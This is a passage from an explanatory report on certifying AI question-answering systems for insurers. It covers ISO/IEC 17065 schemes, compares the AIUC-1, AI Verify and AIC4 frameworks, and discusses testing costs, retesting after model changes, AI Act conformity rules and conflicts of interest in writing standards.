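Neither law would help the insurer much with an ordinary wrong answer about a burst pipe. The Texas law prohibits uses such as intentional discrimination and deliberate encouragement of self-harm. Colorado's covered discrimination in important decisions. A policyholder who lost money by relying on a wrong answer would more likely sue under contract, consumer or insurance law. The insurer could then offer its certificate and test results as evidence that it took care. The test results would probably be more persuasive, unless they showed that the insurer knew its error rate was too high.

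### Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065

A company that wants a certificate for the AI system itself needs product certification. ISO/IEC 17065 governs the bodies that issue such certificates but contains no product requirements. These requirements come from a certification scheme, which is a set of rules for one type of product, process or service. The scheme specifies what the product must achieve, how the certification body will check it and what happens afterwards.

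Suppose a group of insurers writes a scheme for systems that answer questions about cover. It might work like this:

1. The supplier applies and names the exact version of the system.
2. A testing laboratory draws 1,000 questions from the logs of the insurer that will use the system.
3. Two claims specialists grade each answer, and the system passes with at most 4 errors.
4. Somebody at the certification body who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to grant the certificate.
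5. The laboratory repeats the test every three months and after each change of model.

An insurer could answer its question far better with a certificate under this scheme than with one for a management system, because a supplier whose system gave wrong answers 4% of the time would almost certainly fail the test. The scheme owner has to make all the choices that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the organisation, including the threshold and the sample size. ISO/IEC 17065 would not prevent a badly designed scheme from setting the threshold at 20%.

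According to ISO's introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can include certification to ISO/IEC 42001. The product certification body can then use the existing certificate "to avoid double tests". Clause 7.4.5 of ISO/IEC 17065, which covers evaluations completed before the supplier applied, requires the body to take responsibility for the earlier results and satisfy itself that whoever produced them was competent. If the scheme's owner wants suppliers to put a mark on the AI product, ISO/IEC 17030 applies to the mark.

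In the insurers' scheme, the certification body could accept the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that the supplier controls its documents, handles complaints and reviews its risks. The certificate could not replace the 1,000 questions, because the management-system auditors did not ask them. It may be most useful in the last step, retesting after each change of model. The certification body can require a new test only if it learns about the change, and a supplier with a working management system is more likely to record and report it.

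SC 42, the subcommittee behind ISO/IEC 42001, has also worked on ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. The guide can help the insurers design their scheme, but they would still need to agree on what counts as a wrong answer.

### AIUC-1, AI Verify and AIC4

Three existing schemes show how differently "independent testing" can work in practice.

**AIUC-1** is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. Under reliability, it requires outside tests for hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, and for unsafe use of the agent's tools. An auditor checks a company's controls once a year, and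 the technical tests take place at least every three months. This testing makes AIUC-1 the closest of the three to what the insurer needs, although a test for hallucinations can miss an answer that correctly quotes the wrong policy.

**AI Verify** is a testing framework and set of software tools from Singapore. A company can run the tools on its own computers and combine the results with a checklist about its processes. The framework sets no pass mark and does not certify anyone. It is separate from the Singapore pilot, in which outside firms tested working applications.

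The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* matches the framework to the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs the life cycle controls, which include verification and validation, with checks on reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness and other subjects. It pairs the three controls on the use of AI systems, which matter most to a deployer, with a single organisational check. Accuracy is not one of the framework's twelve headings in the crosswalk. A supplier could complete every matched check and still have no count of wrong answers, unless it chose to include one under a heading such as safety or robustness.

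The crosswalk also matches groups of controls with groups of checks, so a supplier that passes a robustness test can't use the crosswalk to show that it has implemented a particular control. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would still have to look at the control itself.

**AIC4**, published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security in 2021, is a catalogue of criteria for AI services in the cloud. The provider defines its performance requirements and tests its own service against them. An independent auditor, usually from an accounting firm, then reports on whether the provider's controls meet the criteria. One type of report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. The other, which is more useful to a buyer, covers how the controls worked over several months. AIC4 covers accuracy under performance, and matters such as logging and backups under reliability, so an insurer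 should read both parts of the report.

| | AIUC-1 | AI Verify | AIC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Agents' security, safety and reliability, including hallucinations | Mainly fairness, robustness and explainability, with further tools for language models | Performance, robustness, bias and other properties of a cloud service |
| Who tests | Outside testers; an auditor checks controls | The company, or a tester it hires | The provider; an auditor checks the evidence |
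| How often | Tests at least quarterly; certificate lasts a year | The company decides | The provider decides; reports often cover 6 to 12 months |
| Threshold | No single error rate for all agents | None | The provider's own |
| Who sees the results | The certificate is public; details normally go to customers on request | The company decides | Normally customers, in confidence |

None of the three gives the insurer a published error rate for its kind of question. AIC4, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets a provider set itself an easy target, but an AIC4 report describes the provider's system and controls in some detail, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fits on a page. The insurer could get the most from AIUC-1 or AI Verify by asking the supplier to include the insurer's questions in the tests and hand over the graded answers.

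### Cost, coverage and conflicts of interest

Testing is expensive to repeat. Grading 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours, so testing every three months takes about 133 hours a year. A supplier with ten insurers as customers, each with its own policy wordings, would need more than 1,300 hours a year to test separately for each one. Large suppliers can pay for this, but a start-up might serve fewer insurers or skip certification.

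The Act originally let only microenterprises use a simplified quality management system. To reduce the burden of its rules, the EU extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies in the July 2026 regulation. The change saves paperwork under Article 17 but does not lower the level of accuracy that Article 15 requires. That level should stay the same because a wrong decision does the same damage whatever the provider's size.

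The insurers could cut the cost of their scheme by sharing a common set of questions about topics such as how an excess works, and adding a smaller set for each insurer. This would give weaker evidence about each insurer's own policies.

Shared questions also become less useful over time, because suppliers fix the errors that each test reveals. The scheme would therefore have to draw new questions for each test, preferably from recent logs.

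Even a good test result can go out of date quickly. Suppose the supplier changes its model at a random moment between two quarterly tests. On average, the next test will be six or seven weeks away, and the insurer will give about 30,000 answers with an untested model before then. With annual tests, the average gap would be six months and 120,000 answers. A scheme that requires a test before each new version goes live closes this gap, but it slows updates that fix errors or security problems.

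Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing one language model with another could well qualify. A provider can avoid a new assessment for certain changes by describing them in advance, which is reasonable for a system that keeps learning but could be too generous if the description is vague. A deployer should therefore check which changes the provider has planned for.

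Those who write the rules and sell the tests also have interests of their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company benefits when more companies adopt AIUC-1. Its link to insurance also gives it a reason to be strict, since an insurer that covers an agent's mistakes loses money if the tests are too easy. Whether that reason is enough depends on who bears the losses, because a company that only arranges cover for a commission has less to lose than the insurer that pays the claims.

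European standards have a similar problem, although the committee that writes them is not a seller. According to the Commission's FAQ, the committee consists of experts from industry, society and academia, who apply through their national standards bodies. Companies that will have to follow the standards can therefore help write them. These companies know best how the systems work and what tests are feasible, but they have a reason to prefer requirements they already meet.

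On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. Outsiders have particular reason to want to see how the accuracy standard is developed. Once the Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that thinks the method too lenient will have to prove that the system does not comply.
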